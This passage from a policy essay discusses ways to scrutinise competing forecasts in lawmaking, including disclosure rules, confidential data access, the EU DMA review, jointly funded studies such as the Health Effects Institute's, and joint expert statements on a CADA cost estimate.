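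Companies will object that models contain trade secrets. This is a good reason to protect a client's invoices and contracts, which a data room can do, but a weak reason to hide an assumption about how fast AI will spread. A strict disclosure rule can also exclude sound research. In January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule giving less weight to health studies whose underlying data were not public, which would have counted against work based on confidential medical records. A court struck it down within a month. Rules should therefore allow confidential access as an alternative to publication. Officials might also respond to a disclosure rule by relying on a study without citing it, which would be worse than current practice.

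A small group such as a patients' charity can't supply annotated code, so it needs different treatment. The US Constitution also protects its right to petition the government, as it does a company's. The safest rule would let anyone submit anything and set requirements only for numbers that officials want to rely on. Officials could then check a small group's calculation themselves.

### Reviewing old forecasts

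The DMA requires a review every three years, but setting a date doesn't ensure that the Commission will have the data it needs. The Commission's 2023 template asked gatekeepers for data such as how many people switch services, but let them choose the indicators. Some gatekeepers told Feasey and colleagues that collecting such data was not their responsibility. Feasey and colleagues want the Commission to use its existing power to demand information to prescribe the indicators, and to have a full evaluation method ready for the 2029 review. They warn that both sides would be taking a risk, since the Commission might have to admit that some obligations do more harm than good.

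When a legislature passes a law, it could list the main forecasts from every side and the data that would test them. Companies and campaigners would then know that someone would compare their numbers with the outcome. Most of the expense would come from collecting data for years, and the method can't test forecasts about bills that fail.

### Studies by both sides

Opposing sides can fund research together, as the US government and vehicle makers have done since 1980 through the Health Effects Institute. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early deaths, and they demanded its data. The institute gave independent analysts confidential access to the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the result. The reanalysis took about three years, which is too long for most bills. Two well-funded sides could also agree on a research question that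 ignores everyone else's concerns.

A quicker method is to have the opposing experts write a joint statement of what they agree on and why they differ, as English courts often require. On CADA, the Commission and ECIPE disagree about the share of workloads in the strictest tiers; one assumes 10% and the other 20%. Each could rerun its estimate with the other's share, and they could publish all four totals. Ministers would learn within weeks how much of the gap between €18 billion and €33.3 billion comes from that assumption.
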